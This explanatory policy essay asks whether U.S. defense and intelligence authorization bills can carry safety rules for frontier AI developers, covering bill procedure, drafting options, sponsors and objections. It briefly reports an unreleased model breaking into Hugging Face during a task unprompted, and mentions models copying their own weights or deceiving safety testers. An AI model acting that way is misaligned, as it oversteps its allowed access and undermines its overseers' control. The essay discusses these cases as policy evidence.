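# Can Defense and Intelligence Bills Carry Safety Rules for Private AI Developers?

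## Defense bills and the three ways a law can reach an AI developer

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual United States law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending on the military, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs and other defense activities. Congress has enacted one for every fiscal year since 1962 and uses it to pass many other measures. AI policy is a recent addition. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened inside the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The 1,259-page act for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) has a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

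Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A standalone bill has no deadline and usually needs 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Members also disagree about whether a federal law should also override state AI laws, known as preemption. The White House pushed to include preemption in the FY2026 defense bill, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise confirmed in December 2025 that it would be left out, as the law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

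Some lawmakers have therefore started to write AI safety rules as national-security measures, so that the rules fit a bill likely to pass. A national-security vehicle is a defense, intelligence or export-control bill or law that contains a rule which might otherwise need its own statute. Such rules apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. There is no single legal definition of a frontier developer, and each bill sets its own threshold.

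### The two annual bills

The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It authorizes spending but does not provide the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains. The money comes from a separate appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the Senate's FY2027 version of that bill at nearly $1.1 trillion. The NDAA matters more for its policy provisions, which set what the Defense Department must do, what it may not do, and on what terms it may buy.

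The intelligence authorization act is the equivalent for the intelligence agencies, written by the House and Senate intelligence committees. Much of it is instructions to officials. For example, one provision in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give inspectors general seven calendar days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who intends to contact the committees. Congress has sometimes passed the act on its own, including two years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation for FY2014 and FY2015*. In other years Congress has passed it as part of the NDAA. It did this with the 2026 act, which AIP, the American Institute of Physics, describes as having a variety of provisions on AI and biotechnology.

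Congress adds to the defense bill as it moves toward passage, and the tables of contents show roughly how much. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has four divisions, beginning with the Defense Department, military construction and the Energy Department's nuclear work. The last enacted version, Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has eight, and the additional ones include the State Department, intelligence and Coast Guard authorizations. The comparison is rough because the two texts are from different years.

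Counts of the AI provisions in the FY2026 act vary depending on what each source includes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists 37 AI-related sections, while Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen provisions in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

### From markup to signature

In a typical year, the president submits a budget request in February and the committees then hold hearings. By late April or May they are ready for markup, the meeting at which members debate a draft and vote on amendments. The House committee marks up its bill in public, which takes 12 to 20 hours according to its former chairman Mac Thornberry (2021). A member whose amendment touches on another House committee's subject typically needs a waiver letter from that committee's chair. The Senate committee generally marks up its bill in closed session.

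Each bill then goes to the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee proposes which amendments members may offer, sometimes hundreds of them. For FY2027 there were 312, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, debate proceeds largely by unanimous consent, and any 41 senators can hold it up. Most of the senators' proposals that succeed are adopted without a separate vote, as part of a manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the bill's floor managers offer together. The Senate passed its FY2026 version 77-20 in October 2025 after 17 votes on individual amendments and one such package, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Senate, House Start Crafting Conference 2026 NDAA*.

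The two chambers must pass identical text, so negotiators have to merge their bills. The traditional method is a formal conference committee, whose report neither chamber can amend. For FY2026, the leaders used what Roll Call described as an informal conference process, in which the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees bargained privately. Either way, the negotiation is closed, and outsiders learn little while it runs. In November 2025, the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said that a narrow set of issues remained but did not disclose which, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025).

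The final steps took less than two weeks. Committee leaders announced their agreement on a Sunday evening in December, MeriTalk reported. The House adopted the text that Wednesday, December 10, and the Senate followed on December 17, according to Everstine's *Senate Sends NDAA To Trump's Desk*. The president signed it the next day. Lobbyists therefore write to the committee leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) by name to Rogers and the other three leaders, Adam Smith, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed.

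Journalists and lawmakers call the NDAA a must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress treats as too important to let fail. Congress does so partly because most defense authorities expire at the end of the year, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Defense Policy Bill Talks Heat Up in Congress* (2025), and partly out of habit. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years since 1979 in which a defense authorization became law after a presidential veto. The bill is normally late, becoming law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1.

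No rule obliges Congress to keep the habit up, and the FY2027 bill has strained it:

- On June 30, 2026, the House voted down the terms of debate, 198-224.
- On July 14 Senate Democrats, objecting to the war with Iran, blocked the Senate committee's bill from reaching the floor, the subject of CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote was 50-46, ten short of the 60 needed.
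- On July 22 the House passed its version by four votes, 216-212, under terms that attached a disputed voter-identification bill, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a House-passed text with a Senate committee's draft. The closed negotiation can go ahead without a Senate-passed bill. *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that lawmakers considered moving straight to final talks a year earlier, when the Senate's FY2026 bill was stuck on the floor. Still, anyone who plans to pass an AI rule through the NDAA is relying on a strong custom, and on a bill that can stall over matters unrelated to AI.

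### One rule, drafted three ways

A provision in the final text can take one of three forms, and only the last two place obligations on AI companies. A directive to the Pentagon tells the Defense Department to do something. A purchase condition binds a company only because it sells to the government. A direct duty is a legal obligation that applies whether or not the company sells to the government.

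The difference is easiest to see with a single rule. Suppose Congress wants to hear about thefts of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and can strip out its safeguards. The three drafts that follow are illustrations and come from no actual bill. Written as a directive to the Pentagon, the rule might read:

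> Not later than 180 days after the date of enactment, the Secretary of Defense shall establish a process to receive and assess reports of the theft of AI model weights, and shall brief the congressional defense committees on that process.

As a purchase condition, it would work through the department's contracting rules:

> The Secretary of Defense shall amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement to require each contractor that supplies an AI model to the Department to notify the Department within 72 hours of discovering the theft of that model's weights.

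And as a direct duty:

> A frontier developer shall notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of discovering the theft of the weights of any frontier model it has trained. A developer that fails to do so shall be liable for a civil penalty.

| | Directive to the Pentagon | Purchase condition | Direct duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The Secretary of Defense | A company with a contract that contains the clause | Every company above the bill's threshold |
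| What triggers it | A date on the calendar | Discovery of a theft while the contract is in force | Discovery of a theft |
| Who enforces it | Congress, through oversight | The Defense Department, as a customer with contract remedies | The Commerce Department, through penalties |
| Can the company escape by declining government business? | It has nothing to escape | Yes | No |

Under the directive, a developer that lost its weights could lawfully choose not to tell the Pentagon. Even the Secretary's duty depends on Congress following up. For example, section 1535 of the FY2026 act required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to plan for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public indication by June 30 that the committee existed, though the department had no obligation to announce it. One senator, Jim Banks, had written to the Secretary in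 March to ask for a staff briefing. Congress can apply more pressure than that. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's FY2027 bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

A committee can also issue a softer version of the directive in the report it files with the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on navigating the NDAA explains that instructions in these reports have no legal force, although agencies generally treat them as a mandate.

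The purchase condition is easy to misread because its text also begins with an order to the Secretary. It binds a company only after officials rewrite the contracting rules and the company signs a contract that includes the new clause. Section 1513 of the FY2026 act works this way. It requires the department to develop a security framework for AI systems, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering by adversaries, and to apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. To do so, the department must amend the contracting rules "or take other similar action", which lets it choose something looser. A contractor bill from Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand also uses a purchase condition.

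Once the clause is in a signed contract, the department can enforce it as any large customer would, by withholding payment, ending the contract or refusing the next one. A developer that sells only to businesses and the public never takes on the duty, and a contractor can be free of it from then on by letting the contract run out. The draft above covers only the model that the company supplies, so it would not require a report if a thief took the weights of a stronger model kept in-house. The drafters could widen the clause to cover every model the contractor trains, but the contractor would then have more reason to turn down the contract.

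Only the direct duty covers every frontier developer, and it is the hardest of the three to write. Its drafters must define a frontier developer, choose an agency with the staff to receive reports, and set a penalty large enough to matter to a very rich company. They must also explain why a rule for commercial firms belongs in a defense bill when other committees oversee commerce. All of this is possible in principle. The FY2026 act restricts American investment in advanced technology, as MeriTalk reported, and an investor cannot avoid such limits by turning down Pentagon work. But those restrictions apply to investments and do not require an AI developer to test a model, secure its weights or report a theft.

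On paper, then, a supporter of safety rules would choose the direct duty. Whether defense and intelligence bills are a good way to get one depends on three empirical questions. The first is whether the rule can get past the committees that claim jurisdiction over the subject and through the closed negotiation. The second is whether it is still binding in the final text or has become a request for a briefing. The third is whether it covers the right risks. Theft of model weights by a foreign spy is plainly a national-security problem. It is less clear that a defense bill would cover a model that misleads its own developer's safety testers, with no foreign adversary or military customer involved.

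## The case for putting frontier AI rules in defense bills

Some lawmakers think a defense bill can deal with that kind of model. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed an amendment to the FY2027 NDAA that would let AI developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Its definition of an AI security risk, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers AI that could substantially reduce its developer's ability to monitor or control it, including through deception, even if no foreign adversary is involved.

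The argument for the strategy has five premises, and different supporters stress different ones:

1. The gravest dangers of frontier AI (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, theft of models, loss of control) are matters of national security.
2. Security measures attract votes from both parties.
3. The NDAA passes every year, while stand-alone AI bills stall.
4. Defense bills have regulated private business before.
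5. Congress can pass a narrow rule now and widen it later.

Anyone who accepts all five points has good reason to write a safety rule for the next defense bill rather than wait for a general AI law.

### Rules for companies and limits on the military

Some lawmakers want the defense bill to include AI safeguards that set rules for the companies that develop AI. Others want safeguards that limit how the military uses AI, which would not regulate the companies' own conduct.

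Banks is in the first group. In October 2026 he and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed their contractor bill, which would make large AI suppliers report to the Pentagon on their security and on dangerous model behavior. They gave different reasons for it in emails quoted in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Gillibrand worried that the Pentagon was "moving toward deploying incredibly powerful AI technology without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks worried about theft by adversaries and wanted the Pentagon to have "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats".

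Sen. Adam Schiff is in both groups. He presented the antitrust proposal as a defense against China, which he accused of trying "to steal American technological advancements in AI", in a statement from his office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Earlier in the year he was also drafting limits on AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that might be added to the defense bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, thought a contractor could reasonably believe that some uses should be off limits to the military. The Center for American Progress, a liberal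 think tank, asked for similar limits in October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Whose conduct it concerns | Stated worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption for security cooperation | Schiff, Banks | AI developers, who gain a permission | Theft by China, loss of control |
| Contractor reporting bill | Banks, Gillibrand | Developers with large Pentagon AI contracts | Insider threats, unsafe deployment |
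| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks | Companies that export advanced chips | China's military power |
| Limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance | Schiff | The Defense Department | Misuse by the government |

Lawmakers who support one purpose may not support the other. A Republican who wants to hear about stolen model weights may see no reason to restrict how the Pentagon uses a model it has bought.

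### AI dangers as security risks

Banks has made the security case in letters to the administration. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown advanced hacking abilities, he wrote that the conversation "must extend well beyond cyber". In the same letter, which his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he raised doubts about "the ability to keep powerful AI systems under our control". He asked which incidents companies should have to report, such as China stealing a model's weights or a model trying to copy its own weights elsewhere. He also asked what the government could do if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, to stop sharing information voluntarily.

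That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Nobody had told it to break in, and OpenAI took several days to realize that its own agent was responsible. Banks cited the break-in in a letter to the Treasury Secretary, writing that threats can emerge during internal testing, so oversight that starts when a product goes on sale would miss them (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). A day earlier, Gillibrand, Schiff, Kelly and two other Democratic senators had cited the same incident and supported action against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves" (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

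A similar House amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), lists model autonomy and strategic deception alongside chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told the president that frontier models pose broad national-security risks and that voluntary oversight is no longer enough.

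The premise that frontier AI risks are security matters is easy to defend for weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Extending it to loss of control requires Congress to treat an accident inside an American company as a security matter even when nobody has attacked the country. The Hugging Face case supports that extension because it ended in a real intrusion.

The security case can also be an argument for going faster. In the May letter, Banks wrote that the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research. His amendment with Schiff would let companies agree among themselves to delay a risky model, but that does not mean he would require them to delay it.

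### Support from both parties

The antitrust proposal has an unusually broad coalition. A lead sponsor from each party in each chamber introduced it as a separate bill on July 23, joined by seven more House members, five of them Republicans. Its endorsers included Google, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks.

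Security bills also tend to do well in committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its FY2027 authorization 14-3, according to *Gillibrand Announces Wins In The Committee-Passed FY2027 Intelligence Bill* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office. The Congressional Research Service reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill 44-12, while its Senate counterpart's vote was closer, at 18-9. By the final House vote, with the voter-identification measure attached, the House bill's margin had fallen to four.

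Stand-alone AI bills also have sponsors from both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described three, each sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal program to assess AI systems, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" requirement, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed the broader Frontier Act. The defense bill offers an advantage only if some members who would vote against a general AI law would vote for the same rule as a security measure.

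The closest evidence comes from controls on chip exports. Sen. Jim Banks and Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who agrees with him on little else, led a push to put three chip export bills in the NDAA. In July, Banks's office (2026) reposted a news report that the Senate manager's amendment would include all three. But those bills restrict sales to China, and the antitrust exemption gives companies a legal protection that at least one of them wants. It is much less clear that the same coalition would vote for a rule that imposes costs on American developers.

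### The NDAA's record of passage

The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act was the 65th in a row (Wilson 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*) and passed the House 312-112 (Goss, *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress has continued to pass these acts even when the usual procedure failed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* shows that the chambers never set up a conference committee for four of the five most recent acts. For FY2026, the negotiators put their text into an unrelated bill.

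Some years were much more difficult. *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) documents the first four cases below, and *McCarthy threatens to hold up key defense bill until next year* (Harris, 2022) reports the 2022 threat.

| Fiscal year | What went wrong | How the bill became law |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The Senate rejected the negotiated text, 42-48 | Negotiators produced a second version, which the president signed on October 7, 1975 |
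| 1979 | President Carter vetoed it in August 1978 | Congress passed a new bill, signed on October 20 |
| 1989 | President Reagan vetoed it in August 1988 | Congress passed a new bill, signed on September 29 |
| 1996 | President Clinton vetoed it in late December 1995 | Congress passed a new bill, signed on February 10, 1996 |
| 2021 | President Trump vetoed it | Congress overrode the veto |
| 2023 | House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy threatened to hold it until the next year | Congress passed it in December 2022 anyway |

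The defense bill does become law, though often late and sometimes only on the second attempt. The provisions inside it do not always survive. Carter objected to a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier and Clinton to a missile-defense plan, and both times Congress saved the bill by dropping the item. An AI rule that a president strongly disliked could be dropped too.

That possibility is realistic. In September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, Solender reported. Sen. Jim Banks has presented his measures as Trump's own policy. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his office says the act "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on chip exports. The office announced the act's inclusion in the defense bill on July 14, the day Senate Democrats blocked that bill from the floor.

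Stand-alone AI bills stalled in 2026, which supports the other half of the premise. Hawley and Blumenthal had to write to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". A speaker who thinks this can easily ignore a stand-alone bill, since nothing else fails if he does. Ignoring the NDAA is much harder, although he can still try to keep a particular provision out.

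Lawmakers have now tried to pass the antitrust exemption both in a defense bill and as a separate bill. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed a House version as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators had secured a place for the exemption in the defense legislation earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The sponsors introduced the separate bill nine days after the Senate vote failed. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must start again.

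### Precedents for regulating business

Sen. Adam Schiff's office says the antitrust bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. Existing law has no equivalent for AI threats, according to the office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). An article in Just Security makes the same comparison to the 2015 act. It argues that AI developers face a collective-action problem because a company that takes extra time over safeguards may lose ground to competitors, and no company can stop foreign copying alone.

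The 2015 act is a good precedent for what the bill would do but a weaker one for putting it in a defense bill, because Congress passed the act in a year-end spending package. The act also made sharing voluntary.

Defense bills offer tougher examples. The best known are the export-control and foreign-investment laws that Congress enacted in the FY2019 NDAA. Banks's chip proposal would add another. It would require companies to get a license before shipping advanced AI chips to certain countries, and it would ban blanket approvals.

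These precedents show that a defense bill can bind private companies. Supporters of a frontier safety rule also need them to extend to what a company does inside the United States, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it in-house without exporting chips or taking foreign investment.

### Starting narrow

The contractor bill is the clearest example of starting with narrow rules. Vincent described it as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes rules for the whole industry. Banks similarly called a White House order on AI and cybersecurity a blueprint for handling other dangers, including AI that improves itself without human help, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

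An annual bill makes it easy for Congress to return to a subject. According to Lawfare, the FY2025 act gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a basis in statute, and the FY2026 act gave it a new security task. The Schiff–Banks bill would also make the center one of the bodies through which developers could coordinate. Chip policy has also built up in steps. Banks's office says that his GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025, and that the administration used its core principles in a January 2026 rule. The office says the AI OVERWATCH Act would now write that rule into law.

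Neither example shows Congress turning a modest duty on AI developers into a larger one. For that to happen, a later Congress must want to go further, and the first rule must be one that can expand into a larger duty. An antitrust exemption can cover more kinds of cooperation, but it will not become an obligation to cooperate. A purchase condition has a similar limit. The contractor bill applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. Congress could lower that threshold to $1 million and cover many more contractors, but the bill would still place no duty on a developer without a Pentagon contract.

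## The case for keeping commercial AI rules out of defense bills

Many of the arguments against using defense bills for commercial AI rules come from the fight over a failed attempt in late 2025 to use the NDAA to block state AI laws. Others come from disputes over chip exports, contracting rules and voter identification. Most also apply to frontier safety rules. Defense committee leaders worry that adding such rules could keep a defense bill from passing, and technology companies worry about what the rules will cost them. Advocates of open lawmaking worry that the public will not see an important rule until it is too late to change it.

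### The risk to the defense bill

The leaders of the armed services committees see the NDAA as a bill the military depends on and do not want to lose it over something else. In December 2024, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, urged the Speaker to drop disputed provisions affecting transgender people and bring up a bill that "supports our troops and their families", Fox News reported. In July 2026, in the committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on Upcoming House Vote for FY27 NDAA*, he warned of "poison pill" amendments, which cost a bill the votes it needs, and of overriding state and local laws "under the guise of military readiness". Neither statement was about AI safety, but the same reasoning applies to any rider, an unrelated measure attached to a bill that is likely to pass.

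The NDAA needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Senators who agree on ships and military pay may disagree about AI, so an AI rider can lose votes the bill already had. In 2025 Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren asked fellow Democrats to oppose the entire NDAA if it blocked state AI laws, according to MeriTalk. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) quotes Mike Rogers, the House committee's Republican chairman, as saying of the proposal that "it doesn't have enough support". Even Steve Scalise, who had wanted it in the bill, said afterward that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit" because it needs a coalition of its own, PYMNTS reported.

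The clearest recent case of a rider delaying the NDAA is the voter-identification measure. House leaders planned to attach it after the House passed the bill. NOTUS's article *Johnson's Defense Bill Gamble Collapses* reports that some conservatives wanted it "baked" into the text instead. Thirteen of them joined Democrats to defeat the terms of debate in June, MeriTalk reported, and the House did not pass the bill until three weeks later. Rogers had urged members to proceed with the bill, arguing that the country needed it to rebuild its defense industry and deter China.

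The second part of this objection is that defense committees end up writing rules on subjects that other committees and agencies know better. An aviation provision in the FY2026 bill shows how this can happen. After an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the bill required collision-avoidance technology in military aircraft flying in the area but let military leaders exempt some flights on national-security grounds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, said the measure would allow unacceptable risks to the public, but the armed services leaders stood by it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Spar Over Air Crash Safety Tech in Defense Bill* (2025).

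The same could happen with an AI rule. The federal office that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which the armed services committees do not oversee. The House sent the Frontier Act, its main stand-alone bill on frontier AI, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. By custom, the leaders of such committees have a say before provisions in their areas are added to the NDAA, but that is different from holding hearings and writing the text themselves.

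Supporters of including AI rules have a good reply to the concern that the rules would endanger the bill. Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, called the Democrats' July block of the FY2027 bill a "new low", according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026). That dispute was over the Iran war and the bill's cost, not AI. Congress has also used the NDAA for broad security policy before. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction, started as a proposed NDAA amendment.

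They can also answer the point about expertise, at least for chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42-2 in January 2026, according to Lawfare. It also advanced versions of the other two chip bills that senators planned to add to the NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by Sen. Jim Banks' office. In those cases, the expert committee did its work first, and the defense bill was a way to enact the result. No duty on frontier developers had reached that stage, and the Frontier Act was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September.

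### Industry requests for a clean bill

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) calls for a defense bill without riders. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in November that such a bill would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at the technology trade group TechNet, takes a more moderate position. She agrees that the United States should keep its most advanced technology away from adversaries, but warns that the NDAA is increasingly used to carry export-control proposals and that Congress must get the details right.

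Companies have some reason to worry about how AI rules in a defense bill would be carried out. The FY2021 NDAA restricted the Pentagon's purchases of printed circuit boards from certain countries, and the contracting rules were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The department did not start writing those rules until July 2, 2026, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for software companies. That left suppliers six months to rebuild their supply chains, which takes much longer. A rushed AI rule could create a similar problem if Congress set a firm deadline for developers and the responsible agency then took years to explain the requirements.

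The circuit board example supports longer lead times and clearer definitions, but it is weak evidence about which bill Congress should use, because an agency can be just as slow to carry out a stand-alone law. The trade group itself asked negotiators to add a fix to the final FY2027 text, even though neither chamber's bill contained one.

Businesses that lobby on the NDAA often want riders of their own. In its October letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported an extension of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, and a bill on organized retail crime. It also asked Congress to drop a section restricting stock buybacks and dividends at companies with Pentagon contracts, which it said could drive some contractors out of defense work.

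The companies' commercial interests are easy to see in some of these requests:

- Nvidia opposed the 2025 proposal to put American chip buyers first. The proposal had supporters in both parties, but negotiators removed it from the FY2026 bill, ArcaMax reported.
- The Business Software Alliance counts OpenAI and Microsoft among its members. It supported sections of the FY2027 bills that would speed up the Pentagon's use of AI and require its generative AI platform to offer more models.
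- The same group opposed a 72-hour deadline for contractors to report Chinese-linked hardware or software in their networks. It noted that they already have to report cyber incidents.
- In 2025 the technology industry was lobbying hard against AI rules in New York and California while President Trump urged Congress to block state AI laws, possibly through the defense bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

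The third item most resembles a frontier safety rule, because a duty to report stolen model weights would probably also have a short deadline. The alliance did support a requirement that contractors adopt a policy for handling reports of software flaws, because it followed existing federal guidelines. A safety rule based on standards that developers already use might therefore meet less resistance than one that sets new standards.

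Supporters reply that delay is also risky. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group tied to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, promoted a coalition letter asking for stronger chip controls in the NDAA. Its government relations director, Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, said China was working to close the gap in AI through smuggling, remote access to cloud computing and distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. In her view, leaving the provisions out of this year's bill would help China catch up.

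### Public text and a civilian regulator

Hospitals, schools, banks and armies can all use the same frontier model. A rule for its developer therefore affects many people who would not think to testify before a defense committee. Advocates of open lawmaking want those people to be able to read a draft, point out its mistakes and see how members vote.

They made this argument most forcefully about the attempt to block state AI laws. Neither the House nor the Senate had passed a version of the NDAA that included the measure, and its backers had released no text, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of ARI, called it "the worst kind of backroom politics". In a letter from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross (2025), a group of House members called the measure inconsistent with the purpose of the NDAA and asked House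 leaders to take up bipartisan bills instead.

The short timetable strengthens this objection, even for uncontroversial provisions. MeriTalk reported that the final FY2026 text ran to more than 3,000 pages in its draft format. The House voted on it three days after its release, so a member would have had to read about 1,000 pages a day to finish it before the vote.

Measures that safety advocates like can also move through defense bills with little public notice. The text of the antitrust exemption had been public since July, but its earlier inclusion in the defense bill was still not widely known when Gold reported it in September.

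The Frontier Act shows how a more open process can change a bill. Its sponsors first published a 269-page discussion draft, which Mollenkamp described as focused mainly on model safety and effects on workers. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then revised it. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill and said "that process worked".

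The revised bill would create the civilian oversight that a defense bill usually lacks. Developers that broke its rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The US attorney general could enforce the rules, and so could state attorneys general who opted in. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the outside organizations that assess developers were independent of the AI industry.

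The sponsors could also respond publicly to new evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language to the FRONTIER Act on containment, meaning keeping a model inside the systems where its developer intends it to run. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted a committee vote in September.

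Supporters of the defense route reply that an open process is of little use if it produces no law. Peters himself said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". The Frontier Act, like any pending bill, expires when this Congress ends. Meanwhile, the government may make safety policy even less openly than in the NDAA negotiations. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" approach. An AI rule in the NDAA would at least become published law, but that is a weak answer to anyone who wanted to fix the rule before it took effect.

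### What the objectors want instead

People who want AI rules kept out of defense bills disagree about where, or whether, Congress should write them. In *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the defense bill "wholly distinct from tech regulation" and asked for strong national protections as a "regulatory floor", which would leave states free to do more.

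Others mainly want Congress to leave state law alone. More than 280 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, wrote that states may be better placed than Congress or federal agencies to respond as AI changes, MeriTalk reported. States adopted about 100 AI-related laws in their 2025 sessions. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) also opposed using the NDAA to limit state authority, as did a group of House members in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025).

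These two positions are compatible only if the federal law does not override the states. According to BillTrack50, the Frontier Act would block new state requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while preserving state authority over areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors. A state lawmaker who objects to a defense rider could therefore object just as strongly to the Frontier Act, the leading civilian alternative.

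Some objectors want fewer rules altogether. Tiahrt wants to spare the chip industry, and Republicans in Congress have largely favored limited restrictions on AI. For them, keeping AI rules out of the NDAA is a success even if no other law follows.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does not oppose the defense bill itself. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) called the NDAA "the right vehicle" for rules on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. Existing policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define the phrase, and the Pentagon can change the wording without a vote in Congress. ARI's request is consistent with its earlier complaint because rules for the Pentagon's own weapons fall within the subject of a defense bill, and ARI made the request months before the final negotiation.

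### The facts in dispute

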